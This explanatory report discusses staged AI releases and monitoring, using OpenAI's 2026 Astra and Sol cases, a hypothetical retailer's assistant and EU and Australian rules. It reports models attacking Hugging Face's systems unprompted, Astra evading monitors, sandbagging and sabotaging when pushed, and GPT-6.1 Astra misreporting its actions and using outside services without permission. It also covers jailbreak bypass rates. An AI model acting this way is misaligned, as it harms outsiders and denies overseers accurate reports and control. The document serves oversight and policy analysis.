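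Few application teams will come near OpenAI's thresholds, but the retailer can use them as a model for its own rules. For example, it could deny the assistant access to any action that could cost more than $10,000 or endanger a person until a tested blocking monitor is in place.

### Astra crosses the Critical threshold

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold in August 2026. A month earlier, during an internal cybersecurity test, some of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that researchers could measure their full abilities. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Its customers were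 using the better-protected products, but the internal test affected an outsider, as the false tip in Philadelphia had.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training during which the company secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Before the pause, it had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run in which a model used tools. After deciding on 7 August that its new model Astra might be Critical, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

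Under these rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent that has broken into another company's network could do a lot of harm in that time, so people responding to alerts can't be the only protection.

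By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release until it judged the safeguards sufficient. In the company's tests of attempts to trick a model into forbidden cybersecurity work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

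That still leaves about one request in 12 for other safeguards to catch. If a classifier blocked 90% of those, 0.85% would get through. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would then have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, even if every session were examined. OpenAI therefore also looks across conversations, and makes the model refuse more requests from accounts that seem risky. The retailer would also need to notice a customer who tries 100 wordings of the same refund request.

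OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra launched on 3 September, says that monitoring covers all external work in which the model uses tools. The monitors check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, users may be able to review the action and continue, but tasks started by other companies' software stop. The company expected this to cause more friction at first than it ultimately intended. OpenAI had full monitoring of tool use at launch but staged the release of Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, initially limiting them to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

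Full coverage didn't mean high recall, however. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being noticed, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught by the internal monitors. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Either better behaviour or a fall in the monitors' recall from, say, 0.8 to 0.4 would explain that difference. OpenAI has separate evidence of better behaviour from a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra never tried to attack surrounding systems, whereas Sol without its production safeguards did so 56% of the time.

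OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides the company's safeguards into three stages. OpenAI confines models to sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and guards against misuse and misalignment during external deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools.

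According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains these models without internet access and stops the work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has got online. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. That doesn't include the time it takes to notice that something is wrong.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes moving the decision earlier still, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It describes a full "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, as something to work towards.

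### Strong safeguards for a few customers

Developers can restrict access in addition to using blocking monitors, or instead of using them. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI did both with GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. As the model wrote its answers, classifiers checked them for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. In higher-risk cases, the classifiers could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and withhold the answer if it broke the rules.

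OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to look for ways around these safeguards. The preview was partly meant to test whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. Trusted partners suit this test because nearly every alarm they set off is false. They can't show how well the safeguards withstand criminals, so OpenAI relied on automated attacks and expert testers for that.

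AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google also withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and released it only on a restricted basis for the time being.

Critics object that this kind of release favours a few customers and gives governments a say in who they are. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6. According to Bloomberg, as cited by The Stack, 20 partners had access at first. Their competitors had to wait, as did anyone else who wanted to use the model to protect their own systems. OpenAI made much the same objection, saying that government control of access shouldn't become the long-term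 default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

OpenAI replied that a short preview was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. It has since also argued that defenders should get access first, because it believes there is now a brief "defender's window" in which AI can help people find and repair flaws before attackers have the same abilities.

This is a good reason to give some people access before others, but it doesn't justify any particular list. A bank with a large security team is easy to vet, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the help more but is less likely to be chosen. The reply also doesn't address the competitive disadvantage to companies whose rivals get early access. Publishing the selection criteria and setting a fixed end date for early access would answer much of the objection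 without weakening the safeguards.

The problem is milder in the retailer's staged rollout. If the retailer picks 1% of customers at random, nobody gets in through influence, and those left out can still talk to a human agent.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not go ahead with GPT-6.1 Astra. The rollout hadn't begun, although some headlines said OpenAI had halted it. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had aimed to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, so OpenAI had no public users to move back to an older version.

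News reports disagree about whether OpenAI delayed the model or abandoned it. Beaumont (2026) calls it a delay in the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Zeff reports that OpenAI scrapped the release and would concentrate on making future models safer. Zeff's account is more specific because it includes what the company planned to do instead.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it pressed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Both faults make a small, closely watched release less attractive. A user who reads a false account of what the agent did is less likely to report a problem, and an agent that uses outside services can harm people who don't use it.

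Waiting was also easier for OpenAI because customers already had GPT-6 Astra. A team that delays an update loses only the improvement if its old version works well. The retailer would lose more by delaying its first launch, because it has no earlier assistant to fall back on, though it still has its human agents.

Scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that OpenAI hadn't published enough to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, argued that such choices shouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove the cause. OpenAI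 will therefore need new tests to show that a later model is safer, just as the retailer must measure a monitor on cases it didn't use for tuning.

### What the law requires at launch

The main monitoring duty in the EU's AI Act, Article 72, applies to companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The retailer's assistant probably isn't one, unless it also assesses customers' creditworthiness. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, in proportion to the risks and according to a written plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which the provider must complete before putting the system on the market.

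A provider must have a monitoring plan at launch, but Article 72 doesn't specify what share of sessions the provider must examine. Other articles require that high-risk systems record events automatically and that the organisations using them keep the logs they control for at least six months. A team can meet these recording requirements without anyone reading the logs.

The Act comes closer to requiring full monitoring for the worst risks. A provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks to an acceptable level and design it so that people can interrupt it. If the first failure could kill someone, a provider would struggle to defend launching without a check that can stop that failure. But that duty comes from the severity of the risk, so a provider of a less dangerous system could reasonably examine only a sample.

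These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and staged access, where a company can start with vetted users and widen access based on what monitoring finds. The code therefore lets companies combine restricted access and monitoring, and doesn't specify how extensive either must be.

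OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet this code and California's law on frontier AI. It counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risks are too high. When it accepts the remaining risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so would no longer hold. For harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to sway an election, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A company can install monitors for this serious harm before launch but may have to learn from real use what to look for.

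Australia's standard for government agencies is stricter about staged releases. *Statement 35* requires agencies to phase in a release and check that the whole system is ready, including its code, model and data. It recommends, but does not require, real-time monitoring and alerts during the release as part of avoiding service interruptions. *Statement 38* separately requires agencies to monitor systems in use.

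| Rule | Who it binds | What must be ready at launch | Must the release be staged? | Must every session be examined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 | A monitoring system with a written plan | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | A judgment that the remaining risks are acceptable | No, but it is a listed option | No |
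| Australian standard | Government agencies | Readiness checks on the whole system | Yes | No |

A retailer required to have a monitoring plan could comply with one that examines only 1% of sessions. An inspector can confirm that the plan exists by asking for the document, but to find out whether it would protect anyone, they would also have to ask what share of sessions each monitor examines, how many planted failures it catches, and which actions it can stop.
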